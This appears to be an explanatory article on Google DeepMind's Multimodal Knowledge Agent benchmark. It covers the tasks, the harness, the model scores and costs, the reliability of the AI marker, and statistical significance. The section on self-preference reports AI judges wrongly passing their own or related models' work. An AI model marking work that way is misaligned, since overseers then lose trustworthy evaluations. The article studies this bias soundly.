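# Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's test of visual office work

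## What did Google report in November 2026?

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA), a test of office work that depends on reading images. Each of its 200 tasks consists of a folder of working files, such as blueprints, circuit diagrams, X-rays, charts or maps, and a request for professional work, usually a report, slide deck or spreadsheet. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's design and gives the scores of four leading AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came a close second and cost about a sixth as much to run.

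### Benchmarks, agents and tokens

Google's test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so that people can compare AI models. Google keeps the 200 tasks private because a model trained on leaked answers could repeat them without having the skill that the tasks are meant to measure. It released ten other tasks for anyone to download, one for each of the ten sectors of the economy that the test covers.

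"Multimodal" in the name refers to models that take in images as well as text. Most leading models can do this, but Singh and colleagues argue that agents given a folder of files tend to convert everything to plain text and work from that, even when the conversion destroys information they need. For example, converting a floor plan to text leaves a list of room names and dimensions but loses the position of the walls.

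An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. A model by itself only takes in text and images and produces a reply. To turn it into an agent, engineers place it inside a program called a harness, which gives it the task and carries out its instructions. The model might begin with a command to list the files in the folder. The harness runs the command and sends back the list, the model replies with a command to open one of the files, and so on. Each exchange counts as one turn. In MKA, the model can run code, look at images and search the web, and the job normally ends when the model declares its files finished. All four models worked with the same harness, tools and limits, so differences between their results should come mainly from the models.

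AI companies measure and price the use of their models in tokens. A token of text is often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and images count as tokens too. Companies charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, including any reasoning before its answer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) prices Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A million tokens is more text than most novels contain, but an agent uses them quickly because the harness normally resends the model the job's history at every turn. A file that the agent opened early on can count as input dozens of times.

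### The four models

Three companies made the four models, all recent when the results came out. The oldest was GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reports that its release began on 3 September 2026. A limited set of organisations had it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow over the next few days. OpenAI described the model on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, as state of the art in fields including professional work, the kind of ability that MKA tries to measure.

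The comparison includes two Anthropic models. Anthropic released the first, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it performed as well on most work as Claude Fable 5.1, then the current Fable model. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic listed vision among the areas where Fable 5.2 had improved.

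On 28 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Gemini 4 Carbon as Google's strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a post on the company's blog. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* that only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it at first. Google released the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

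The benchmark therefore appeared on the day Carbon went on general sale and one day after Fable 5.2 did. Singh and colleagues give no dates for their test runs. Their results describe the market in the second week of November. By 20 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) had listed two newer models from the same companies, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google's partner in the project was Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings. It maintains Stirrup, the open-source harness in which all four models worked, and hosts the public leaderboard, for which it runs and grades the private tasks itself. Google's blog post presented MKA as a benchmark developed with Artificial Analysis, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) says that the Google DeepMind team built the test and that the two partners launched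 it together. The technical report has 31 authors, all of whom work at Google DeepMind.

### The scores and the costs

Singh and colleagues ran each model once on each of the 200 tasks. The table gives the average score and the average cost.

| Model | Maker | Release in 2026 | Overall score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 73.26% | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November (announced 28 October) | 71.89% | $5.63 |
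| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | 70.98% | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | From 3 September, in phases | 69.34% | $6.03 |

Google's score, the overall weighted satisfaction rate (Overall WSR), is the share of an expert's yes-or-no checks that the work passed, with important checks counting for more. A score of 73% means that on an average task the work passed checks carrying about three quarters of the marks, not that the model completed 73% of the tasks. An expert receiving such a report would still have corrections to make, and couldn't tell from the score alone how serious they would be. For example, a wrong total in a cost estimate may matter more to a client than a dozen correct headings.

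Google's headline measure, Climb-WSR, counts only a harder subset of the checks. The four models rank in the same order on it.

The cost is an estimate of what a customer would pay to use the model at each company's list prices, and it includes nothing else. At these averages, running all 200 tasks once costs about $7,060 with Fable and $1,130 with Carbon. Each task took a human expert between three and eight hours to prepare and solve, so the difference of about $30 per task may not matter much to a firm that needs a single important document, but it would matter to one that wants thousands a month.

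The table shows little relation between score and cost. The four models' scores lie within four percentage points of each other, while their costs differ by a factor of six. Fable's lead over Carbon is 1.37 points, which Google's researchers treat as too small to rule out chance. Carbon was the cheapest to run, but it cost only 40 cents less per task than GPT-6 Astra, which had the lowest score.

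### Three accounts of one result

Google published the result in a post on its company blog and in a technical report linked from the post. Rohan Doshi, a product manager at Google DeepMind, and Ben Caine, an engineer there, wrote the post, *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026). They published it at 16:00 UTC on 10 November, the same minute Google announced Carbon's general release, with a one-line description inviting readers to see how Gemini 4 Carbon performs. The benchmark was a research release that also served as launch-day material for Carbon.

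The post's wording fits that purpose. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*, an article of 12 November on the news site PPC Land, quotes the post's central claim that Carbon "achieves #2 in quality among the models we tested" and does the work at a sixth of the cost of the top-scoring model. Rijo points out that Doshi and Caine did not name that model. The claim is accurate and makes clear that Carbon did not come first. But a customer who read only the post would not have learned which model scored higher, although it had gone on sale the day before.

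In their technical report, Singh and colleagues were more direct than the blog post about which model came first. They name Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Carbon in the abstract, give both models' scores, and add in the same sentence that Carbon used 5.7 times fewer tokens. They later call the top three models "statistically indistinguishable" on the headline measure, and in their conclusion they describe Carbon as "matching top deliverable quality" at much lower cost. This makes a stronger case for Carbon than the blog post does, since a tie at a sixth of the price is a better result than second place at the same price. But if the top three cannot be told apart, "#2" is a more exact rank than the evidence supports, and Carbon's true place could be first or third.

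The same reservation applies to the announcement that Artificial Analysis, Google's partner, published on 10 November. The first key result it lists is that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on multimodal knowledge work. Artificial Analysis used the harder measure, on which it reported 57% for Fable, 54% for Carbon and 53% for Opus 5.5. Carbon is also second on its leaderboard, which covers more models than Google's report, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon and smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes Google's claim to second place somewhat stronger than a ranking of four models would.

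Artificial Analysis reported slightly different costs of $31.97 a task for Fable and $6.29 for Carbon, which makes Fable about five times as expensive. The multiple is 6.26 in Google's report, and Google's blog post rounds it to "6x". Fable costs more by a roughly similar margin in both sets of figures, but the exact multiple is less settled than the blog post implies.

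## What does the test ask an AI agent to do?

Each MKA task begins with a request like one a manager or client might send. It describes the situation, lists the requirements and names the finished product. Singh and colleagues divided the 200 tasks equally among ten sectors: engineering, construction, software and data, science, healthcare, education, finance, business, law and government, and logistics and mapping. The tasks cover 83 occupations, from common ones such as accountant and architect to narrow specialisms such as marine underwriter, wildlife biologist and telestroke neurologist (a doctor who assesses stroke patients remotely). Each occupation has only two or three tasks on average, so the test can't show how well a model would do in a particular job.

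Professionals from these fields, each with at least five years of experience, wrote the tasks. Another specialist in the same line of work then checked that each one was realistic and correct. Google says it chose occupations "where day-to-day work is inherently visual" (quoted by Rijo). The scores are therefore a poor guide to office work in general, much of which consists of text and spreadsheets.

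### The files and the finished work

The 200 folders contain 1,459 files. Each folder holds between 2 and 45 files, with a mean of 7.3 and a median of 6.

| Type of file | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF documents | 628 | 43.0% | Floor plans, piping schematics, company filings, leases |
| Images and scans | 334 | 22.9% | Circuit drawings, CT scans, route maps, handwritten forms |
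| Spreadsheets | 159 | 10.9% | Balance sheets, claims registers, bills of materials |
| Word documents | 149 | 10.2% | Operating procedures, purchase agreements, witness statements |
| Map data and text files | 88 | 6.0% | Municipal boundaries, email threads |
| Slide decks | 51 | 3.5% | Board briefings, presentation templates |
| Plain data tables (CSV and TSV) | 50 | 3.4% | Telemetry logs, clinical trial tables |

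PDFs and images make up two thirds of the files, but a file's format is a poor guide to whether an agent has to look at it. A program can usually extract the text of a PDF lease without losing anything important, but it would lose the walls in a PDF floor plan. Artificial Analysis says agents need the visual files to complete the tasks. Google tested this by removing Carbon's image-viewing tool, which lowered Carbon's overall score by about five points.

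In 176 of the tasks (88%), the agent has to create or modify a file. The most common products are PDF reports (45 tasks), Word documents (42), slide decks (34) and spreadsheets (32). Nine tasks require an image, such as a map or diagram, and eight require a small web application, such as an interactive dashboard. The other 30 require a written analysis in plain text, and in 24 of those the agent gives its answer in its final message.

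This makes MKA different from older tests of visual ability. In MMMU-Pro, for example, the model receives a question with the relevant image and answers in a single turn without tools. An MKA agent has to work out which files matter, combine what it finds in them and build a document that someone else could use. It may also need to check how its work looks before submitting it, because a chart that covers half a table is much easier to spot on the page than in the code that drew it.

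### A solar survey of Nottingham

Google's ten public tasks did not count toward the models' scores, but they show what the work is like. In the logistics and mapping task, the agent acts as a geographic data analyst and assesses which of a city's council buildings would suit rooftop solar panels.

The folder has nine files. One is a picture of a map with no labels. Several contain map layers, which are sets of shapes with coordinates, for administrative boundaries, building outlines and heritage protection. There are also grids of numbers that give the height of the surface at one-metre resolution, measured with laser pulses (LiDAR), and the amount of sunlight that reaches each spot. A spreadsheet lists the council's properties, and a text file gives the rules for screening buildings.

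The agent first has to identify the study area. The map shows the area but doesn't name it, so a program that extracts text would find nothing useful. The agent has to look at the map and work out that it shows the City of Nottingham, perhaps by comparing the outline with the boundaries in the administrative layer. If it picks the wrong area, it could do every later step correctly and still recommend the wrong buildings.

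Next, the agent has to join the layers. An analyst would normally discard everything outside the city boundary, then lay the building outlines over the grids to get heights and sunlight values for each roof. The heights help show how a roof slopes and what might shade it. The property list identifies the buildings the council owns, and the heritage layer identifies buildings whose protection might rule out panels. The screening rules then determine which buildings remain and how to compare them. Most of this is ordinary programming, and an agent that has identified the city can do it without looking at another picture.

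The agent must deliver a Word report with maps placed among the text and a ranked table of the five best council buildings. The expert who wrote the task supplied 62 yes-or-no checks for marking the report.

### Staff movements and loose machinery

In the public task from business, a workforce planning analyst reviews a year of staff movements between 15 departments. Two of the six files are alluvial charts, which show movement between groups as bands that are wider where more people move. One covers voluntary departures and the other involuntary ones. The agent has to follow the bands across both charts and work out which departments most and least often send staff to each of the others. It also has headcount records, rules for breaking ties, a logo and a branded template, and it delivers a two-sheet workbook. Here the agent has to read images through much of the job, because the numbers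 it needs are in the charts.

The engineering task is more mathematical. The agent prepares a six-slide laboratory lesson on backlash, the small gap between moving parts such as gear teeth. A part with backlash moves freely across the gap until it touches either side, and different equations apply in each state. The agent reads the dimensions of the gap from a mechanical drawing and follows a flowchart for switching between the equations. It then has to find a motion that repeats exactly, meaning that the part's position x and velocity v return to their starting values after one cycle of length T, so x(T) = x(0) and v(T) = v(0).

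A reference paper in the folder describes multiple shooting, a way to find such a motion. The solver divides the cycle into short segments, guesses the position and velocity at the start of each, and calculates where each segment ends. It then adjusts the guesses until every segment ends where the next begins, and the last ends where the first begins. The slides must plot the results as phase portraits, charts of velocity against position on which a repeating motion forms a closed loop.

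A model could read the drawing perfectly and still fail much of this task because of a calculation error. MKA's overall score combines reading and calculation, and also depends on whether the agent followed the slide template. It therefore measures success at visual office work, which requires more than reading images accurately.

### How long the work takes a person

Rijo, summarising Doshi and Caine's blog post, writes that each task represents a project that takes a seasoned professional three to eight hours. Singh and colleagues, however, write that an expert spent three to eight hours in total on assembling the files for each task, solving it and writing the checks for marking it. Each task has 71 checks on average, and the experts wrote a justification for nearly all of them, so the checks alone may have taken a good part of that time.

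The technical report is the better guide because it comes from the people who built the test and specifies what the hours covered. According to the report, the authors solved the tasks in less than three to eight hours, but Google doesn't say how much less. A colleague opening the folder for the first time might also need longer than an author who has just chosen the files and knows what is in them. The published figures are therefore not enough to calculate how many hours of human work an agent's run would replace.

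### One run from start to finish

MKA uses Stirrup, a harness that Artificial Analysis released in December 2025. Stirrup leaves the method to the model instead of setting a fixed sequence of steps (Artificial Analysis, *Stirrup*, 2025). Singh and colleagues chose it partly because it is simple and comes from outside Google, so no model would benefit from a harness designed around it. However, customers often use a model in its maker's own software, where it may perform differently.

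For every task, the harness starts a fresh Linux environment, isolated from other runs but connected to the internet. It includes common programs for reading and making documents, such as LibreOffice (a free office suite) and Tesseract (which converts pictures of text into text). The first message to the model contains the request and the name and location of each file, but not the files themselves.

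From then on the model works through four tools:

- `code_exec` runs commands and Python programs, for up to five minutes at a time.
- `view_image` adds a picture to the model's input so that the model can see it.
- `web_search` searches the web.
- `finish` submits the work and ends the run.

Artificial Analysis lists one more, a web-fetch tool for reading a page at a known address. Its *Core Concepts* documents that Stirrup's standard set-up provides search and fetch together. Google may have removed the fetch tool for its own runs or just left it out of its description. The difference probably matters little, because an agent with internet access can download a page with `code_exec` anyway. The internet access is a more important caveat. Singh and colleagues say that it resembles real working conditions but acknowledge that it may let an agent look up information it was supposed to get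 from an image.

The image viewer accepts ordinary picture formats such as PNG and JPEG, but not PDFs or slides. To see a page of a PDF, the agent has to render it as a picture with `code_exec`, then open the picture with `view_image`. If the detail it needs is too small, the agent can crop or enlarge the picture with more code and look again. It can extract the page's text with a single command, so it can finish a whole job without seeing any of the drawings.

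Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) includes records of short Stirrup runs from another benchmark, which uses scientific images. One question asked for the approximate weight of a protein, judged from the position of a faint spot against a scale. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in six turns. It checked the size of the image, opened it, made a copy four times as large, opened the copy, wrote its answer and finished. Claude Sonnet 5.5, another Anthropic model, reached the same answer in 18 turns by measuring positions in the image and calculating the weight. Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, viewed images 20 times over 27 turns and answered incorrectly, apparently because it used the position of the spot's printed label.

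MKA tasks can require much more of this. In one, the agent must decide whether a workshop's equipment could make a part shown in a technical drawing. Carbon called the image viewer 23 times to look at different areas of the drawing. In another, Carbon called the viewer 68 times while searching the photographs in a road inspection report for damage missing from the written log. That run took fewer than 68 turns because a model can use several tools in one turn.

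A run can last for up to 250 turns or eight hours, whichever comes first. During the last 20 turns, the harness adds a warning with the number remaining. If an agent runs out of turns or time, Google grades whatever it has produced and doesn't give it a second attempt. An agent that produces nothing, for example because it refuses the task on safety grounds, scores zero.

Long runs are also limited by the model's context window, the number of tokens it can take in at once. Stirrup allowed up to a million tokens where the model supported it. When a run fills 70% of the window, the harness shortens the history, which is called compaction. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes compaction in another Stirrup test. There, the model summarizes the work done, the current files and the remaining steps, and the harness then clears the earlier turns, keeping only the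 original request and the summary. If compaction works the same way in MKA, an agent that has studied a floor plan for 50 turns keeps only what it wrote down about the plan, and has to open it again to check anything else.

No person takes part during the run. If the model replies without using a tool, the harness prompts it to continue. An agent that stops to ask what the client meant therefore gets no answer and has to make its own assumption, whereas a human professional could usually email the client. When the agent considers the job complete, it calls `finish` with a list of its files. The tool checks that each file exists, but not that its contents are right, and the session ends.

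## How is the work marked, and can the AI marker be trusted?

After an agent submits its files, a second AI model marks them against the yes-or-no checks that the task's author wrote. Singh and colleagues call each check a criterion and the full list for a task its rubric. The 200 rubrics contain 14,284 criteria, with 20 to 150 in each.

A typical criterion states the expected answer, such as a total within a given range, so a marker can apply it without seeing the blueprint or the balance sheet. The author's justification records where in the input files the answer comes from and, if necessary, how to derive it.

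### From checks to a score

Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5. Weights of 2 and 3 are the most common, at about 26% of criteria each, and only 4.7% of criteria have a weight of 5. The score for a task is its weighted satisfaction rate (WSR), the weight of the criteria that the work passed divided by the weight of all the criteria:

WSR = Σ(w × s) ÷ Σw

Here w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the work met that criterion and 0 if it didn't. An invented rubric for the Nottingham solar survey, much shorter than the real one, shows how the formula works.

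| Invented criterion | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the study area as Nottingham | 5 | Pass | 5 |
| Ranks the correct five buildings | 4 | Fail | 0 |
| Leaves out buildings with heritage protection | 3 | Pass | 3 |
| Gives the total suitable roof area to within 5% | 2 | Pass | 2 |
| Includes a legend on the map | 1 | Pass | 1 |
| Total | 15 | | 11 |

The report passes four of the five checks, but its WSR is 11/15, or 73.3%, which happens to be Claude Fable 5.2's average on the whole benchmark. Despite that score, a client who followed the report would put panels on the wrong roofs.

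The overall score (Overall WSR) is the mean of the 200 task scores. Every task counts equally, so a criterion matters more in a short rubric. If the other criteria have average weights, failing one criterion of weight 5 loses nearly 10% of the marks on a task with 20 criteria and just over 1% on a task with 150.

The authors also recorded which criteria depend on others. For example, ranking the buildings depends on identifying Nottingham. About 30% of criteria have such a prerequisite, but the formula ignores these links. An agent that makes an early mistake therefore loses later marks only where the mistake leads to a wrong answer. If it failed to identify Nottingham, it would still get its mark for the map legend.

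Rijo reports that, according to Doshi and Caine, the checks are weighted 75% on factual accuracy and 25% on visual design. The formula doesn't include this weighting, and Singh and colleagues don't sort the criteria into accuracy and design. They label 94.5% of criteria as primary objectives and 5.5% as secondary, but those proportions don't match the 75/25 split, and the formula doesn't use the labels. The most likely explanation is that accuracy checks carry about three quarters of the total weight, in which case 75/25 describes the mix of checks and doesn't change the calculation. The ten public tasks come with their rubrics, so anyone could roughly check the figure by sorting those criteria by hand.

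### Climb and regression criteria

Many of the criteria are easy, because the experts wrote one for everything a task required, including basic formatting that current models routinely get right. To separate the easy criteria from the hard ones, Google gave the tasks to four earlier models: its own Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If all four passed a criterion in at least two of three runs, Google labelled it "regression". It labelled the rest "climb". In software testing, a regression is the loss of something that used to work, and the regression criteria test whether newer models can still do what older ones could.

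The rule produced 6,396 regression criteria across 180 tasks and 7,888 climb criteria across all 200. Applying the WSR formula to each group separately gives Regression-WSR and the main measure, Climb-WSR. All four models in the comparison scored above 95% on the regression criteria, so those criteria do little to distinguish the models.

A climb criterion isn't necessarily hard for every model. If three panel models passed a check every time and the fourth passed it only once, it counts as climb. On tasks where the panel consistently ran out of context, Google also labelled every criterion as climb, even the simple ones. Marking mistakes add a few more, because the panel's results came from the same AI marker as the final scores. Requiring two passes out of three limits the effect of a single mistake, but it doesn't help if the marker makes the same mistake every time. Climb-WSR is therefore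 best read as a score on checks that at least one of four older models couldn't pass reliably.

### How the AI marker works

The marker, which Google calls the autorater, is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Artificial Analysis runs it at a medium reasoning setting for the leaderboard. Like the tested models, Luna works as an agent in Stirrup, but it has no web access. It receives the original request, the rubric, the submitted files and the tested agent's final message, and it marks every criterion for the task in one session.

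The autorater needs to run code as well as view images because the files hold information in different places. A program that extracts text from a spreadsheet will miss its charts, while a picture of the same spreadsheet shows the results of formulas but not the formulas themselves. Google published the full instructions, which go into detail about such problems. For a spreadsheet, they direct Luna to:

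- convert the file to PDF, turn the pages into images and look at them;
- export each sheet as plain data as well, since a wide table can run off the edge of a page;
- read the formula or calculate the value if a total appears blank, because LibreOffice doesn't always work out formulas in files made by a program.

Other instructions cover text hidden inside Word tables and reports that appear one page too long. Luna should usually pass these reports, because LibreOffice and Word lay out pages differently. Luna must write its reasoning before marking each criterion, and name the files it relied on.

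Most of these warnings are about failing work that deserves to pass, and far fewer are about the opposite mistake. This imbalance may have made the autorater somewhat lenient, and its errors do tend to be lenient ones.

The autorater doesn't receive the task's input files. This makes marking simpler, because it can compare the work with the answers in the rubric without solving the task again. But it also means that a mistake doesn't affect the score unless a criterion covers it. If a solar report invented a planning restriction on one of the buildings and no criterion concerned restrictions, the autorater couldn't detect or record the error, though an expert client might notice it.

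### How often experts agreed with it

To test the autorater, Singh and colleagues took 50 tasks from nine of the ten sectors and chose one model's submission for each. Three experts marked each submission independently, without knowing which model had made it. They could see the input files and had to explain each verdict in writing. Google also ran the autorater three times on each submission.

The autorater agreed with the experts on 96.2% of judgments, and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%. Both figures give more weight to important criteria. Raw agreement can flatter a marker, however, because two markers who pass most of the work will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In Google's sample, one side passed 69.1% of the criteria by weight and the other passed 69.9%. If they had handed out those passes at random, they would both have passed a criterion 48.3%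 of the time (0.691 × 0.699) and both failed it 9.3% of the time (0.309 × 0.301). Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 57.6%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the markers actually achieved:

κ = (0.962 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576) = 0.91

Google reports a kappa of 0.911, calculated from unrounded figures. This is a strong result, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It also supports the decision to withhold the input files, because experts who had them rarely reached a different verdict.

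Singh and colleagues attribute the near-perfect agreement between experts to the rubrics, which mostly cover facts such as calculated values and required fields. That is plausible, but the choice of criteria probably helped too. The study included only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, to concentrate on substantive requirements. Criteria with weights of 1 and 2 make up 48% of the benchmark's checks and, by a rough calculation from the published shares, about 28% of the total weight. Nobody has reported how well the autorater marks them, and Google acknowledges that the 96.2% may not apply exactly to low-weight formatting checks. If a quarter of the marks do depend on visual design, the study may have left out a large share of them.

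Google also compared whole-task scores and found that the autorater's correlated with the experts' at 0.966. This shows that the autorater can tell good work from bad across different tasks. But each task in the study had only one submission, so the experts never marked two models' attempts at the same task. The study doesn't directly test whether the autorater can tell apart models whose average scores differ by a point or two, as the leaderboard requires.

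### What the errors do to a gap

Measured against the majority verdict of the three experts, the autorater was wrong on 3.8% of criteria. On 2.4% of all criteria, it passed work that the experts had failed, and on 1.4% it failed work that they had passed.

| Error | Share of all criteria | Rate where it could occur | 95% confidence interval for that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pass | 2.4% | 7.1% of criteria that experts failed | 3.6% to 11.4% |
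| False fail | 1.4% | 2.1% of criteria that experts passed | 1.2% to 3.1% |

The conditional rates in the third column show how the errors affect a score.

 *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a statistics paper on AI judges, gives the standard relationship. The autorater passes 97.9% of the work that deserves to pass and 7.1% of the work that doesn't, so in percentage terms:

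observed score = 0.979 × true score + 0.071 × (100 − true score) = 7.1 + 0.908 × true score

If two models had true scores of 70% and 75%, the autorater would give them 70.7% and 75.2%, shrinking the gap from 5 points to about 4.5. Any other gap would also shrink by about 9%, and the better model would always stay ahead. Fable's observed lead of 1.37 points over Gemini 4 Carbon on Overall WSR would correspond to a true lead of about 1.5 points. The scores themselves would hardly change, because the two kinds of error cancel out at a true score of about 77%.

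Random errors aren't a serious problem for the averages either. If the errors were independent, they would largely cancel out over thousands of criteria and would typically move the difference between two models by only about a quarter of a point.

Marking errors would distort an all-or-nothing score far more, because it counts only the tasks where the work passes every check. The average task has 71 criteria. If each has a 2.1% chance of a false fail, a flawless submission would get a perfect mark only about 22% of the time (0.979 to the power of 71). Google doesn't report such a score, on the grounds that a single missed minor check or marking error could fail a whole task. Artificial Analysis does use one for GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long documents, but that test has only about 13 criteria per task. Google's choice is sensible for such long rubrics, but it gives readers no estimate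 of how many submissions a client could use without changes.

The reassuring result about gaps depends on the autorater making the same errors at the same rates for every model, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the judge-invariance assumption. If the assumption fails, even fairly small differences in error rates could matter. Suppose Fable and Carbon both deserved 72%. A false-pass rate of 9.5% for Fable and 4.6% for Carbon would produce Fable's whole lead. So would false-fail rates of 1.1% for Fable and 3.0% for Carbon.

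Google's study can't rule out differences of that size, because it covered 50 submissions in total and Singh and colleagues report error rates for all the models together, with wide confidence intervals. The rates could differ between models. Some false passes occurred because the file included the correct value as an alternative to the model's actual answer, which would help a model that tends to hedge. Some false fails occurred because the autorater required particular wording, or read an interactive page's code without running it. None of this shows that the autorater favoured Fable, and the errors could just as well have favoured Carbon.

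*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard correction, which measures a judge's error rates on a sample with known answers and uses them to estimate the true score from the observed one. Google published uncorrected scores. Correcting them with one set of error rates for both models would barely change the comparison, for the reasons above. A useful correction would need separate rates for each model, so experts would have to mark many more submissions.

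### Does an OpenAI judge favour OpenAI's model?

AI judges tend to overrate their own work and that of related models, a bias researchers call self-preference. Google chose a judge from outside the Gemini family to avoid favouring Gemini. But the judge, Luna, comes from OpenAI, as does GPT-6 Astra, one of the four models it marked. Singh and colleagues say they see no sign that Luna favoured Astra, because Astra came last.

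Astra's last place doesn't rule out favouritism, because a favoured model can still come last if its work is weak enough. If Luna had added two points to Astra's score, Astra would have deserved about 67% instead of 69%, and it would have finished last either way. To detect favouritism, we need to know how another marker would have scored the same work.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, made that comparison for medical questions. Eight models from four companies each answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Both ranks were for the same answer, so its quality couldn't explain the difference. On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other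 judges did. All eight showed this preference, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. Telling the models who had written each answer slightly reduced it.

Ranking whole answers leaves more room for taste than checking whether a spreadsheet contains a particular number. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied a format closer to Google's, in which judges give yes-or-no verdicts on individual criteria. They used two tests where a program can determine the right verdict, so disagreements could not be matters of opinion. For work that had failed a criterion, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own work with how often it wrongly passed work by unrelated models.

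In a coding test, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was 20 times more likely to wrongly pass its own failed code than an unrelated model's. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made this mistake with other models' code. Still, the result shows that even a very accurate judge can make errors that strongly favour one model, so the autorater's 96.2% agreement with experts doesn't by itself rule out such a bias.

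The pattern was less consistent on other tests. On a test of following instructions, nearly all the judges favoured their own work, but the preference was statistically significant for only two. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, several judges were harder on their own work than on other models'. GPT-5 again favoured itself, and overestimated its score by about four points compared with a panel of judges. On the objective tests, Pombal and colleagues found that judges similarly favoured models from their own family, which is the relevant case for Luna and Astra. The bias was somewhat weaker when judges saw all the criteria at once, as Luna does.

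These studies used older models, and neither tested a judge that opens files and runs code. They give good reason to check Luna for self-preference, but they don't show how strong any such bias is. As a rough illustration, suppose Luna wrongly passed 10.7% of the criteria Astra failed, 1.5 times the average rate of 7.1%. Astra fails about 31% of criteria by weight, so its score would be about 1.1 points higher than at the average rate.

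A preference of this kind would have little effect on the comparison between Fable and Carbon, since neither comes from OpenAI. It would mainly make both models' leads over Astra look smaller than they are. Luna could still favour Fable or Carbon for some other reason, such as a similarity in style or training data.

Google could test for all of this by having a second judge mark the same 800 submissions, without running the agents again. If Luna scored every model two points higher than the second judge did, it would just be more lenient, but if it scored Astra four points higher and the others two, that would suggest favouritism. The second judge should come from a company with no model in the comparison, because a judge from Google or Anthropic might have its own bias.

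Another option is to use several judges from the start. Artificial Analysis does this for AA-Briefcase, its own test of office work, dividing the rubric checks among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards any one family. Each check always goes to the same judge, so a judge's bias affects only its share of the checks, but the other judges can't outvote it there. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference on the instruction-following test but didn't eliminate it.

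## Is Claude Fable 5.2's lead more than chance?

Fable scored higher than Carbon overall and on the harder climb criteria, while Carbon scored higher on the easier regression criteria. Singh and colleagues published each score with a 95% confidence interval, shown here after the ± sign.

| Model | Climb-WSR | Overall WSR | Regression-WSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.56% ± 3.63 | 73.26% ± 2.45 | 95.71% ± 1.68 |
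| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.34% ± 3.24 | 71.89% ± 2.15 | 96.36% ± 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.01% ± 3.54 | 70.98% ± 2.46 | 95.81% ± 1.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.24% ± 3.25 | 69.34% ± 2.10 | 95.17% ± 1.07 |
| Fable minus Carbon | +2.22 | +1.37 | −0.65 |

The scores need intervals because the averages would have been somewhat different if Google had chosen another 200 tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set, since readers usually want to know about the skill behind a score. Under this assumption, Fable's average on the harder criteria across that larger set plausibly lies between 52.9% and 60.2%.

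Carbon's interval on the same measure runs from 51.1% to 57.6%, so the two models' intervals overlap. But overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ. Carbon's lead over Astra is statistically significant, even though Astra's interval (47.0% to 53.5%) also overlaps with Carbon's.

Carbon's lead of 0.65 points on the regression criteria is too small to mean much. Fable's interval is nearly twice as wide as Carbon's, although both averages are close to 100%. A few very bad results could explain this. By a rough calculation, two zero scores for Fable would account for the extra width and for all of Carbon's lead. Refusing a task is one way to score zero, but Google doesn't report how often each model refused.

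### Comparing the models task by task

To compare two models, Singh and colleagues used a paired bootstrap, which starts from the difference between the models' scores on each task. A computer draws at random from the 200 tasks 200 times, putting each task back after drawing it, so some tasks come up more than once and about 37% don't come up at all. It averages the differences for the drawn tasks, then repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. For Fable's lead over Carbon on Climb-WSR, the interval runs from −0.94 to +5.49 points. Because it includes zero, the lead is not statistically significant.

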